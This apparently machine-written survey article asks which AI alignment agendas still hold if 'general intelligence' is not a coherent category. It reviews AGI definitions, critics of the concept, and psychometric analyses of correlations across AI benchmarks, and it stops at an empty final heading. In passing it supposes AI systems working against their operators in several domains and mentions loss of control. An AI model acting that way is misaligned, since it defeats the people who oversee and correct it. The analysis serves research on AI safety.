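# Which AI alignment research agendas survive if general intelligence is not a coherent category

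## What would it mean for general intelligence to be an incoherent category?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, or what is good. Researchers divide this work into agendas, each with its own problem, methods and assumptions about the systems it applies to. Some researchers try to interpret the computations inside a model, others look for ways to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors, and others test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Much of this work developed around the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Some critics argue that "general intelligence" doesn't refer to a single thing. If they are right, some of the agendas' assumptions are false, and some agendas depend on those assumptions much more than others.

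The term "artificial general intelligence" is younger than the field of AI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud about military technology, and credits Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel with making it popular among computer scientists in 2001. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that its early users were reacting to projects such as Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and wanted the field to go back to broadly capable machines. They didn't need a precise definition to object to narrow systems, but one became necessary when companies and forecasters began predicting when AGI would arrive.

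### Four definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that work with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at most "economically valuable work", which makes paid work the measure of achievement. Morris and colleagues object that some tasks we associate with intelligence have no clear price, and that a capable system may go unused for legal or social reasons.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose classifying AI systems on a grid of performance and generality. Performance runs from Level 0 (no AI) through Emerging, Competent, Expert and Exceptional to Superhuman, and generality is either narrow or general. A system is a "Competent AGI" when it reaches at least the median of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks, including tasks such as learning a new skill. For English writing, for example, the comparison is with adults who are fluent in English.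 In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT as Emerging. They consider only what a system can do, not how it does it. They do not specify which tasks to test or how many a system must pass to count as general.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that at least matches a "well-educated adult" in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in using them. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, count for ten percentage points each, and a score of 100% is AGI. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the total can mislead, because a system could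 score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia.

The most abstract of the four definitions comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would not depend on human senses, goals or hardware, so they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The range includes every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler ones given more weight. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that this measure cannot be applied directly to a real agent. The definition also sets no threshold for AGI, so strictly it treats machine intelligence as a matter of degree.

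These are different quantities, so the same machine can count as generally intelligent by one and not by another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It tests the claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under definitions that count only task performance, failed under the Levels grid and the psychologists' battery, and was undecided under the economic definition for lack of data on whether AI replaces labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, which is reason for some caution about the individual results but doesn't easily explain why they differ so much.

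None of the four definitions requires intelligence to be a single thing. Anyone can count jobs or tasks, add up ten scores, or average over environments, whether or not the parts are related. A definition of AGI can therefore be usable even if the ability it seems to name does not exist.

### Four denials

"There is no such thing as AGI" can mean at least four things, and people often run them together.

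**People do not agree on a definition.** *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes an "illusion of consensus", in which a shared word hides different goals. OpenAI alone has described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, and has reportedly agreed with Microsoft on a test of $100 billion in profits. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang both declared that AGI was here. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. But disagreement about a word is weak evidence that the word refers to nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues also find the term "nebulous", and they take that as a reason to write a better definition, with a fixed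 threshold.

**No system could be good at everything.** Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, partly from the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method works best on every problem. They apply the claim to people too, who are poor at chess compared with software and poor at echolocation compared with bats. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that they confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. Even if Goldfeder and colleagues are right, test scores could still reflect a single ability. All humans could be bad at echolocation and still differ in one ability that affects their scores on every test they take. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves use a common measure for comparing systems, the speed with which they adapt to new tasks.

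**Test scores do not reflect one ability.** People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. Many psychologists attribute this to a general factor, or *g*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan disputes that interpretation, and told Scientific American that such tests capture the values and conditions of their time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes it as surprising that the AI debate has mostly gone on without this literature, since researchers who study mental tests do have a definition of general intelligence. Someone who agrees with Lupyan can reject the complaint about definitions and keep using the Levels grid, because the grid counts the tasks on which a system reaches the median, and a system might reach it with a separate trick for each task.

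**No single mechanism or threshold lies behind the scores.** The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. She considers it an outmoded concept and thinks richer theories explain more. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a reply by the blogger 4gravitons, accepts the point about science but argues that it doesn't rule out AGI. A word processor has no scientific essence either. It bundles many unrelated functions, yet everyone knows what one is, and it changed office work. AGI could similarly be a product that bundles enough tasks that employers stop hiring people to do them.

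One can also accept Vallor's point and still hold that scores rise together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite findings that the capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the computing power used to train them. A common cause like this could improve a hundred separate abilities at once.

The last two denials matter most for alignment. A dispute over wording doesn't change any prediction about a system's behaviour. Few safety arguments depend on a machine being good at literally everything, but many do seem to depend on abilities that tend to occur together.

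### What "general" does in a safety argument

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight notions of generality in machine learning, from variety of tasks to performance that surprises people. A safety argument requires a different list, because it concerns both what a system can do, which researchers call its capabilities, and what it will do, which they call its propensities. A model that could write working malware but reliably refuses has the capability without the propensity. Another model might flatter its user on every subject, including those it knows nothing about, and so have a propensity with little related capability.

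| "General" in the sense of | The claim | A safety argument that leans on it |
|---|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Skills draw on a common source, so they improve together | A model that gets better at mathematics is also getting better at deception |
| Breadth of skills | The system is good at many things, for whatever reason | It could carry out every step of a long plan without human help |
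| Speed of learning | The system picks up new skills from little practice | Tests before release go out of date, because it can acquire a missing skill later |
| One set of goals | The system pursues the same ends in every domain | If it works against its operators in one domain, it will do so in the rest |
| Propensities that carry over | Habits from one domain turn up in others | Honesty that a model learned in conversation will hold when it runs experiments |

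A system can have high ability, breadth, efficient learning or consistent goals without having all the others. The science journalist Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and has practised. On that measure, a model that has read most of the internet may do worse than its range of skills suggests. A mediocre assistant that tries to keep its user online in every application has the same goals across domains without great ability in any of them.

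A system's abilities can also be broad but very uneven, which is now called being "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the term's use for AI to a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who found that the tasks AI could take over did not match the tasks people find easy. The roboticist Hans Moravec had noticed something similar in 1988, when high-level reasoning was easier for computers than basic perception. Jaggedness is relative to people, whose abilities are also uneven, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth. On this view, a system's generality is the minimum level it reaches across all the abilities on the list, even if it performs far above that level on some of them.

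A system's strongest abilities can matter more for safety than its weakest ones. The 2023 Levels paper warned that strong chemical engineering skills combined with weak ethical reasoning might be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues list kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and AI that can run cyber campaigns against power grids. An argument about the risk from either one only has to assume a single dangerous skill, so the system doesn't need to be general in any of the five senses.

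### A test for each agenda

Aguilera Briones rightly remarks that alignment research on behaviour and risk "proceeds without the label" AGI, but agendas differ in whether they need the idea behind the label. To test an agenda, we can identify the problem it is meant to solve and list the premises that the problem and the method rely on. We then remove the premise that a single ability underlies a system's skills, along with anything that follows only from it, and see what is left.

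There are three possible results:

- The agenda stands unchanged, because the premise was never on the list or did no work there.
- It stands if researchers restate it domain by domain, usually at the price of more testing and weaker conclusions.
- It loses its motivation or its method.

An agenda survives, in this sense, if its problem and method still make sense. It may still fail for other reasons.

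Spammers can learn to fool an email filter that scores each message for signs of spam. They misspell the words it penalises, hide text in images, and send variants until one arrives. This works because the filter measures signs of spam rather than spam itself, and senders profit from spam that lacks those signs. The usual response is to collect the messages that got through, retrain the filter on them, and repeat. This relies on four premises: the signs are imperfect, senders gain by getting through, they can tell which attempts worked, and tomorrow's spam will resemble today's closely enough for retraining to help. None of these premises requires the filter or the senders to have a single underlying ability that makes them good at other tasks, so the reasoning behind the method is unaffected if general intelligence is an incoherent category.

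Now suppose the email provider wants to know how far to trust the filter, and tests it only on fake messages from banks, assuming that a filter that catches those is good at filtering in general. Without that assumption, a good result on bank fraud is no evidence about fake invoices, or about bank fraud in Portuguese. The provider can still test each kind of message separately, but that takes more work and leaves out the kinds nobody has thought of yet.

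Filters may pull ahead of senders on bank fraud and fall behind on invoices in the same month. If so, a more ambitious provider that rated every filter on a single scale of "filtering intelligence" would have no single trend from which to predict when filters will overtake senders for good, and so could not set a date to stop paying for defences.

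## What do the critics of AGI argue, and how are they answered?

The best-known critic is Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and Turing Award winner. He said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. Hassabis replied in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder reports the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. In an earlier talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun explained that Meta, where he then worked, preferred the name "Advanced Machine Intelligence" to "AGI" because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized". He also co-wrote the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, which gives the argument in full.

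### Are people general?

According to the paper, evolution equipped people for a narrow set of tasks, so a machine that matched people would not be general. A machine that was good at every computable task would be general, but no finite machine can be good at all of them. By this argument, "AGI" describes either something that isn't general or something that nobody can build.

Goldfeder and colleagues point out that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards. LeCun says this is because the brain can't hold enough positions in memory to search through them as a computer does. On this account, people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't see their own blind spots.

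Hassabis, who says LeCun has confused general with universal intelligence, uses "general" in a weaker sense. He argues that the brain counts as general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data, even if it doesn't act well in every environment. He also finds it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

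Hassabis and his critics can both be right, since he describes what a brain could learn without limits and they describe what it can learn with them. The chess example doesn't settle the dispute, because it shows that people reach a low level at one task, whereas generality concerns how many tasks they can do. A person could be worse than a specialist machine at each of a thousand jobs and still be able to do all of them.

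### The No Free Lunch theorem

The claim that no finite machine could be good at everything rests partly on the No Free Lunch theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues take from a 1997 paper by Wolpert and Macready. For example, suppose there are three mushrooms, each either safe or poisonous, which makes eight possible combinations. A learner is told whether each of the first two is safe and has to guess the third. One learner, the copycat, always guesses that the third is like the second. Another, the contrarian, always guesses the opposite.

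Once the first two mushrooms are known, only two of the eight combinations remain possible, and they differ only in the third mushroom. Any guess about the third is right in one and wrong in the other. The copycat, the contrarian and every other rule are therefore each right in four of the eight combinations.

The tie depends on treating all eight combinations as equally likely. But mushrooms that grow together are often of the same species. Suppose the two combinations where all three mushrooms match have a total probability of one half, and the other six share the remaining half equally. Then the copycat is right two times in three, and the contrarian one time in three.

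Real problems share regularities. Objects stay where people put them, for example, and newspapers all use the same grammar. A learner that exploits such regularities can do well on a huge range of tasks, even though its average over all conceivable tasks is no better than that of a learner that bets against them. Hassabis accepts that any practical system has to specialise somewhat around the problems it meets. Even Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives more weight to simple environments, so the no-free-lunch theorem, which weights all tasks equally, doesn't apply to it.

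Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument for the same conclusion is that a finite supply of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share. If learning to read helps with law, cookery and chemistry, the energy spent on reading serves all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks have a common structure, though it can do harm when they conflict. They cite AlphaFold, which was designed for the single problem of predicting protein structure, as evidence that specialized systems outperform general ones. How much structure the tasks we care about have in common is an empirical question that no theorem about all possible tasks can settle.

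The paper establishes that no system could be good at literally everything, but it leaves open whether the skills of people or models are related.

Goldfeder and colleagues also test existing definitions of AGI by whether the goal they set is feasible, consistent with its own wording and measurable. All seven definitions in their table fail at least one of these tests. Four fail on consistency, including the "well-educated adult" of Hendrycks and colleagues, because matching people isn't the same as being general. The Levels grid fails on feasibility. OpenAI's definition, which refers to economically valuable work, appears twice under different names. It fails once because valuable work is only a subset of all tasks, and once because the list of tasks to test keeps growing. Most of these verdicts depend on reading "general" as "universal", a reading Hassabis rejects. Goldfeder and colleagues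 expect the complaint that this is only semantics, and answer that semantics matter a great deal in the goal of a whole field, since researchers who believe that people are general may try only to imitate them.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts. They don't expect one architecture to achieve this and recommend a variety of models, including "world models", which allow planning by predicting the consequences of actions.

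This definition looks a lot like generality under another name. It covers every human task, as many definitions of AGI do, then adds more tasks and raises the standard to superhuman. But the system only has to be able to learn the tasks, not do them already. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is closest to Chollet's, and differ from him partly in refusing to call it general.

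The No Free Lunch theorem also applies to learning speed, since no learner is fastest on every conceivable task. The proposal avoids this problem by counting only tasks with "utility", a term the paper leaves for others to define. This is reasonable, but defenders of AGI do the same when they restrict themselves to tasks people care about. Measurement doesn't get much easier either, because anyone who wants a single figure for speed of adaptation still has to choose the tasks and decide how much weight to give each one.

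Replacing the concept of general intelligence with that of fast learning may make safety work more demanding, because tests done before release go out of date when a system learns quickly.

### Power instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". The usual picture puts mice, chimpanzees, people and future machines on one line of increasing intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence is not well defined across species, let alone measurable on a single scale.

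Narayanan and Kapoor also think intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. They argue that AI's effects depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, and conclude that it will not be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI.

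Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They worry that greater capability may bring a system more power, and that greater power may lead to loss of control. Researchers who expect superintelligence tend to give up on keeping capable systems from gaining power and try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of model alignment as a defence and would rather keep capable systems from gaining dangerous power through audits, monitoring, circuit breakers and tight limits on what each system can access.

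The comparison with AI-assisted people works only if the people contribute something. The essay concedes that in chess, a person who teams up with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like that. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance already limits how well anyone can do. They argue that tests in which people give a small bonus to charity don't settle the point about persuasion, since people often donate anyway. If the predictions are wrong, the distinction between capability and power still holds, but the reassurance they draw from it becomes much weaker. The comparison also assumes that the AI on the human side is really helping, which is one of the things alignment researchers are trying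 to ensure.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that computers can become more general. They describe the history of computing as a "ladder of generality", on which each step lets a computer do more tasks with less programming effort. But they give a reason to distrust economic definitions of AGI. When a machine takes over a task, the price of that task tends to fall and people move to other work, so the set of economically valuable tasks keeps changing. Their essay supports the view that no single scale or threshold underlies the term AGI, although its argument about scales is conceptual and untested.

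### A resource and not an entity

Eric Drexler's *Why intelligence isn't a thing* begins with an ambiguity in the word "intelligent". We call children intelligent because of what they can learn, and adults intelligent because of what they can do. A person can have one ability without the other, since an adult with a certain kind of amnesia may have great expertise but learn nothing new.

People always learn as they act, but AI developers usually separate the two. They train a model, test it, then release it, and can choose which data the next version learns from. Drexler criticises much of the safety literature for assuming an AI that rewrites itself while it works. He sees AI as a pool of resources in which many models pass tasks to one another and each can run in millions of copies. On this view, "self-improvement" is a collection of research tasks, more and more of which AI performs. Drexler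 has also proposed organising AI as services along these lines.

He is right that intelligence doesn't require a single lasting agent, and this counts against the idea that one mechanism must lie behind all the skills. But "can be separated" doesn't imply "will be separated". In a footnote to the essay, he grants that powerful AI agents are possible and will pose security challenges, but calls their value "surprisingly small" because other arrangements would be equally capable and easier to manage. Companies have been selling agents anyway. The separation is also incomplete in ordinary language models, which can learn some new tasks from examples in a conversation without retraining. Narayanan and Kapoor note that this works only for a limited set of tasks.

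### AGI as a goal for research

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are less concerned with what intelligence is than with what the word AGI does to the field. The illusion of consensus is one of six "traps" that they think it aggravates. The other five are:

- **Supercharging bad science.** A vague goal is hard to test. Researchers can find a pattern in a model, name it "imagination" or a "world model", and never establish that it corresponds to the human ability.
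- **Presuming value-neutrality.** A definition of intelligence includes a view about which abilities are worth having, even when it looks purely mathematical.
- **Goal lottery.** Money, prestige or luck can decide what researchers pursue. The field neglected neural networks for decades for reasons that turned out to be misguided.
- **Generality debt.** Developers who promise a system for everything can put off deciding what it is for. Engineers then can't test it under normal operating conditions, because nobody has specified any.
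- **Normalized exclusion.** People whose jobs or communities AI will affect have little say in its goals, and neither do experts from other disciplines.

The critics recommend many specific goals instead of a single one. An obvious reply is that the field needs a better definition of AGI, and the critics concede that the Levels grid avoids some of the traps by separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about risks. But they object that people want AGI as a goal largely because it promises one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also argue that the word has too many cultural associations for careful definitions to override.

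The paper makes a strong case against AGI as a target, and it establishes that people who use the word disagree about its meaning. It gives examples to support its claim that the word makes matters worse, but doesn't compare research that uses the word with research that avoids it. Most of the six traps could exist without the word. Companies, for example, would still chase benchmark scores if they had never heard of AGI. None of the traps concerns how a model's abilities relate to one another, so a safety researcher could accept the whole paper and still expect a model that improves at coding to improve at hacking.

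### The picture of an individual mind

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Mitchell criticizes the metaphor of chatbots as individual minds. She argues that we think of them this way partly because they call themselves "I" and partly because of the name "artificial intelligence". Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, had wanted to call the field "complex information processing". Some scholars would now class language models with libraries, markets and bureaucracies as technologies that give people access to what others have already learned.

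The metaphor used for AI affects research, law and regulation. Scientists who think of a model as a mind may find it sensible to give it an IQ test. But IQ tests are designed for people who haven't memorised a large part of the internet, so a score that predicts something about a person may predict nothing about a model. In law, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has defended training on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person reading textbooks, an argument that would fail if we thought of the model as a library. People who see AI as a tool tend to propose regulating it like medical devices or cars, while those who fear a rogue agent tend to propose limits on computing power.

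The library metaphor has risks too, because AI agents can edit files and send emails, which a library can't. Someone who thinks only of libraries may never ask what an agent will do when its instructions conflict. Regulators need to know how a system behaves, whichever metaphor they prefer.

Of all these critics, Mitchell comes closest to denying that test scores reflect a common ability. She writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. Her evidence includes a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems and found that several models did much worse. This shows that a good score on one version of a test could be misleading about those models, but showing that models with better arithmetic scores are no better at anything else would require comparing many models on many tests.

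### Two defences of the concept

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AGI already exists. As Erika Johnson describes their reasoning in an article for the University of California, general intelligence requires breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real competence within each. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything, a human-like design or superhuman ability, since no individual person has all of these. They sort the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation and literacy; expert work, such as olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems; and revolutionary discoveries. By their account, current language models meet the first two, which is more than we require of people.

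Defenders of AGI judge a model's intelligence the way we judge a colleague's, from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside its head. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects, in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that a big enough table of stored answers could produce the same behaviour with no intelligence at all. He says we infer intelligence from behaviour in people partly because we know they work roughly as we do. This is a serious objection if we want to know whether a model thinks, but it matters less for safety, because instructions for making a weapon are just as dangerous if they come from a table.

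Chen and colleagues have less to say to someone who doubts that general intelligence exists. Another commenter, Kenny Easwaran, points to the passage where they assume that people have it. They call the opposite view coherent but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse", although LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, holds it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* article, cites the history of intelligence testing as a warning against treating intelligence as "one sort of thing". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ widely and nobody has settled which tasks to compare them on. Chen and colleagues' point that we can recognise clear cases without an exact boundary answers the complaint that the term is vague, but it doesn't show that one ability lies behind those cases.

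Defenders of the concept also disagree about whether anyone has built an AGI. In January 2026, Hassabis described existing systems as "nowhere near" it (Fortune, 2026).

Morris and colleagues offer a more modest defence. They accept that models are jagged and will probably remain so, but keep AGI as a name for a high minimum level of ability. This avoids LeCun's objection, since the minimum applies to a chosen list of abilities rather than to every conceivable task. But the result then depends heavily on the list. GPT-5 scores zero for long-term memory on the list that Hendrycks and colleagues use, so its minimum is zero however well it does in mathematics. According to a summary by the Cambridge research centre CHIA, a *Science* article proposes replacing the single scale with an assessment of whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role.

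Morris and colleagues write that a very jagged system could transform society before its floor reaches the AGI level, and that one with great skill in a narrow area but little common sense could cause accidents. The critics of AGI are no more reassuring. Goldfeder and colleagues want to build systems that outperform people at anything important, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work is discussed in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, describes "savant" systems that are superhuman in some applications and far below people in others. LeCun does argue that AI won't try to take over, but on the separate ground that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. That claim about propensities would need the same support even if general intelligence were a coherent category.

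The capability floor is also meant to help predict dangerous spikes. Morris and colleagues suggest that these become more likely when a model's floor rises, because planning a biological attack, for example, takes both reasoning and domain knowledge. Anyone can calculate a floor, even for unrelated skills, but a rising floor is evidence of a spike in an untested skill only if that skill tends to improve along with the others.

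## Do the abilities of AI models rise together?

Researchers can partly check whether skills improve together by comparing many models' scores on many tests. Psychologists developed the methods for this more than a century ago to study differences between people, and psychologists still disagree about what the results mean.

### Correlation and the general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared the sensory discrimination of 123 people, most of them children, with how intelligent they seemed. He didn't want to decide in advance what intelligence was, so he used several estimates. He used examination results for some pupils, both unadjusted and adjusted for age, and teachers' impressions for others. In one village he interviewed the oldest child, who ranked the others for "sharpness and common sense out of school".

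Spearman measured how closely two sets of results agreed by calculating their correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Suppose three pupils take Latin and music. In Latin, Ann is one mark below average, Ben is average and Cara is one mark above. In music, Ann is one below, Ben is one above and Cara is average. Multiplying each pupil's two differences from the average and adding the results gives 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. Squaring the differences and adding them up for each subject gives 2 for Latin and 2 for music. The correlation is 1/√(2 × 2), or 0.5.

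Performance in Spearman's school subjects all correlated positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. The correlation was 0.83 between classics and French, and 0.63 even between classics and music.

Principal component analysis condenses such a pattern into a few numbers. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between test takers. The second accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and later components continue the same way. With five tests and a large sample, each component accounts for about 20% of the variation if the tests are unrelated, while the first accounts for all of it if they always agree. In between, when every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Small samples produce a larger first component by chance, so careful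 researchers compare their results with random data that has the same number of tests and test takers. Factor analysis is a similar method that excludes variation specific to each test. The general factor usually comes from factor analysis, though some researchers use the first component instead.

### Three explanations for one pattern

Spearman thought that a single general ability contributed to performance on every test, and *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes this as still the most common interpretation.

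Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations could arise without any general ability. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* summarises his theory, in which the mind consists of many small elements, or "bonds", and each test draws on a sample of them. If there are 100 unrelated bonds and each test uses 50, chosen at random, two tests will share about 25. Their correlation will then be about 25/50, or 0.5, which is close to the average for human cognitive tests.

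A more recent explanation is mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, for instance, and reasoning makes it easier to learn words. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, describe a mathematical version borrowed from ecology. Each ability grows towards a limit of its own, *K*, and gets a boost from the others. If two abilities boost each other with strength *c*, they settle at

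*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *c* *x*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *c* *x*₁.

If the two limits are unrelated but vary equally, the final abilities still correlate at 2*c*/(1 + *c*²), where *c* is the number of points each ability gains per point of the other. Even a *c* of 0.25 gives a correlation of 0.47.

Van der Maas and colleagues compare two ways of understanding the general factor. It could be like temperature, which causes the readings on several thermometers to agree, or like an economic index, which summarises many figures without causing any of them. Researchers can't tell from the scores alone which comparison is right, because in simple cases a mutualism model and a model with one general ability predict exactly the same correlations.

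*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* describes a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom were tested again about a year and a half later. Those with better vocabularies at the start gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better at the start gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this, but the theory of a single general ability doesn't. The psychologist Gilles Gignac has objected that the general factor is already stable at age three, when abilities have had little time to help each other, and van der Maas and Kan have published a rebuttal.

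### Correlations between AI benchmarks

To apply these methods to AI, researchers treat each model as a test taker and each benchmark, or standard set of test questions, as a test. One of the larger studies, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Many were near copies of one another, so they didn't count as independent test takers. The researchers removed redundant models with a clustering method, then removed models with similar names and the same number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. This left 591 models. Less strict filters, which left 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave much the same results.

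The models took 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and factual knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac also expected to find four narrower groups of abilities but found only one, which combined reading with knowledge.

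These correlations don't show that models have more general intelligence than people. Models don't get tired, so they can be given very long tests, which produce more reliable scores and therefore higher correlations. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was only 0.63. The tests were also quite similar. Nine of the 12 came from a single collection of exam questions, MMLU, and none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" because the scores might reflect what models had learned more than how well they solve new problems.

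The pattern also holds with other models and tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank on one mathematics benchmark predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

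### Newer and larger models

Some of this agreement arises because AI models improve with time. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary in a group of children aged four to eighteen, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any two tests would put those models in the same order.

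In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute tried to remove the effect of release date. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had results on all five of his main benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and doctoral-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation. Krakauer then fitted a trend line to each benchmark and kept only each model's distance above or below the score expected for its release date. The first component still accounted for 77%, so release date explains some of the agreement between benchmarks but far from all of it.

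Model size has a similar effect. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) looked at 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between them was 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters in each model. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in such studies is a proxy for size. This seems a little strong, since size accounted for just under half of the variation in that factor, and a correlation of 0.48 is still about what psychologists find in people.

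The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to what happened when he analysed each generation of models separately, using four of the benchmarks.

| Models released | Number of models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that companies first followed the same recipe, training ever larger models on more data, and then began to specialise. This may be right, but the figure of 64% comes from only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variation even if the tests have nothing in common. Krakauer acknowledges that he couldn't run the usual comparison with random data for this group or confirm a second factor. The comparison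 between the two middle generations is better, but it has only seven models in each generation. Measured on all five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77% between them.

Krakauer also argues that models trade one ability for another. When he subtracted the general component from the scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. However, the subtraction would produce negative correlations even if models made no such trade. The general component here is nearly a plain average of the five scores, so subtracting it leaves each score's difference from the model's own average, and those differences add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more interesting: competition mathematics with doctoral-level science, and school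 arithmetic with programming.

### Deep and contingent worlds

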